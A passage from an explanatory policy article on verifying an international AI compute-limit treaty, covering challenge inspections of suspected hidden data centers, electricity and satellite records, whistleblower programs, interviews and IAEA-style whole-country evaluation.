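This is a good answer to tens of thousands of tiny sites but a weaker one to Scher and Thiergart's 20 sites, which would need far fewer technicians. Each of the 20 would hold about 300 times as many chips as the registration limit, so its owner could hardly call it innocent, but inspectors would still have to find it. The chip count works however the cheat distributes the chips, but it would have to be extremely accurate, because 100,000 H100s are only 0.05% of a world stock of 200 million.

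### Getting inside a suspected site

Wasil and colleagues suggest challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites suspected of a violation. Their model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has the power to carry out such visits. An AI agreement would need its own version of the 24-day procedure in the Iran deal, with a much shorter deadline.

Unlike uranium, chips leave no lasting traces, so inspectors could lose the evidence if they are delayed. A delay would also give the cheater time to finish training. In 24 days, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times the limit in MIRI's draft, and the owner could then copy the model to another country. A deadline of about a day, like the notice period in the Additional Protocol, would be more suitable.

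Governments will sometimes have good reasons to dispute a visit, and a day is little time to settle a dispute. The rules could therefore let inspectors watch the site's exits and attach a meter to its power supply before the dispute over entry is settled. In Iraq in 1991, inspectors were able to photograph calutron magnets because they saw the trucks carrying them leave and gave chase.

Deciding what should count as grounds for a visit is harder. Under the Iran deal, the IAEA had to tell Iran why it was suspicious, which could discourage intelligence agencies from sharing tips. MIRI proposes letting the United States and China carry out both random inspections and inspections based on suspicion. Nobody has to justify a random inspection, so a government could use one to follow up a tip without exposing its source. A yearly quota would limit the temptation to use visits for harassment or spying.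 Wasil and colleagues cite the New START nuclear treaty, which allowed 18 inspections a year, though those were for declared sites.

The body that decides on inspections also matters more when an agreement has only two main members. The commission in the Iran deal could outvote Iran, but if the United States and China each have one vote, majority rule gives each a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The equivalent between two countries is an automatic right to inspect, with any refusal counting as a violation.

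A building suspected of hiding AI training might turn out to belong to a bank or an intelligence agency. Scher and Thiergart cite a figure that more than 80% of data center power went to non-AI work in 2024, and some data centers run classified government networks. Wasil and colleagues propose giving inspectors enough access to rule out a forbidden training run without revealing exactly what the computers are doing.

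Inspection should be easier at an undeclared site than at a declared one. Unregistered AI chips would already break the rules, so inspectors would not need to read any code or data. They could look for AI chips, compare the serial numbers with the register, and leave if everything matched. A rival would still learn how many chips a military site had, and some governments might refuse inspections for that reason alone.

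### Records in place of physical traces

If the chips are gone, inspectors must rely on records. Wasil and colleagues would require chips to log their activity, and these logs would be the most direct evidence. But whoever runs a hidden site controls its chips and could falsify or remove the logs, whereas records held by other people are harder to change.

Electricity records could reveal a hidden training run, even years later, if its sites used the public grid. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40% of full speed uses about 89 gigawatt-hours, roughly as much as 9,000 American homes use in a year, and splitting it between sites doesn't reduce the total. A run of 10^24 FLOP uses only as much as about 90 homes, so electricity records would be almost useless for enforcing a limit that low.

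Satellite companies also keep old images, which a suspected government cannot alter. The Federation of American Scientists used them to check a data center project in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. Aerial photographs taken in Memphis around the same time showed 35 gas turbines at a data center run by the AI company xAI, which had been offered permits for 15. Analysts could also use old images to see when a suspicious building got its chillers and substation and, if a satellite passed at the right moment, whether trucks arrived just before an inspection.

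Building permits, customs declarations and bank records could add details. American air-quality permits, for example, often list a data center's backup generators. A government hiding a site would control its own permit office, so foreign suppliers' records would be more trustworthy.

These records are weaker evidence than uranium particles. They may show that a building had the power and cooling for 10,000 chips, but not that anyone trained a forbidden model there. An agreement could compensate by requiring the owners of all large computing sites to keep purchase and electricity records for several years, and by treating missing records as a violation.

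### Whistleblowers and interviews

Someone who has worked at the site can explain what the records mean. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs one of the few checks that governments could introduce almost immediately, because the programs need no new technology. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

Money can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a case against the bank Merrill Lynch in which three people received $83 million. But those whistleblowers had their own government's protection. Someone who exposed a secret government AI project would be reporting that government to foreigners, and might have to leave the country first.

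Whistleblowers are a real danger to a government that cheats, but a large workforce doesn't guarantee that one will come forward in time. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance that somebody would report it that year would be 26% with 30 people and 63% with 100. But people in secret programs don't act independently, because their government selects them for loyalty, watches them, and may tell most of them very little. Iraq's nuclear program employed an estimated 27,000 people, yet the engineer who described its calutrons to inspectors defected only after the 1991 war.

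A government could also stop employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. If inspectors interview everyone, a person who wants to report something doesn't have to attract attention by asking for a meeting. Interviewers can also check accounts against each other for contradictions, although Baker and colleagues note that this works only if people cannot lie convincingly.

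The interview list would not include the staff of a hidden site, but it might include their former colleagues, who could mention that several experienced engineers had left for jobs they would not discuss. Some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would have governments track where AI researchers work.

### Weighing all the evidence together

The IAEA deals with weak evidence by evaluating each country's nuclear program as a whole, roughly once a year. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), analysts compare what the country reports, what inspectors find, and other information such as news, trade data and tips from governments. The paper looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools. One counterpart is a confidential inventory of everything in a data center, including chips, memory, networking hardware and cooling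 systems. Inspectors could use it to question a company that declared 10,000 chips but had bought cooling for 20,000.

Combining signals can narrow a search quickly. Suppose 1,000 sites in a country use 10 MW around the clock and one of them is a hidden data center. Suppose also that there are three warning signs, such as unusual cooling equipment, unexplained imports and missing staff records, and that each appears at 80% of hidden data centers and 5% of ordinary sites. A site with one particular sign has less than a 2% chance of being the hidden data center. With two signs the chance is about 20%, and with all three it is about 80%.

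These percentages are invented, and they assume that the signs are independent, which a careful cheat would try to prevent. Inspectors who visited only sites with all three signs would miss the hidden one about half the time, so they would do better to visit some sites with two signs as well.

An evaluation of the whole country may also raise suspicions that nobody can act on. Analysts might conclude that 200,000 chips are missing without knowing which building they are in, and a challenge inspection requires a specific location. Another risk is treating poor cooperation as proof of guilt, as American policymakers did with Iraq in 2003.

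Krawec thinks the inventory reports are unlikely to happen soon, because they would require an international body with the power to demand them. A shared database of public information would be much easier to set up, since researchers could build it without any government's permission. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check which ones are relevant. Epoch AI's database already does part of this for data centers. Most of its sites are in the United States, so for now it would be more useful to Chinese inspectors than to American ones.
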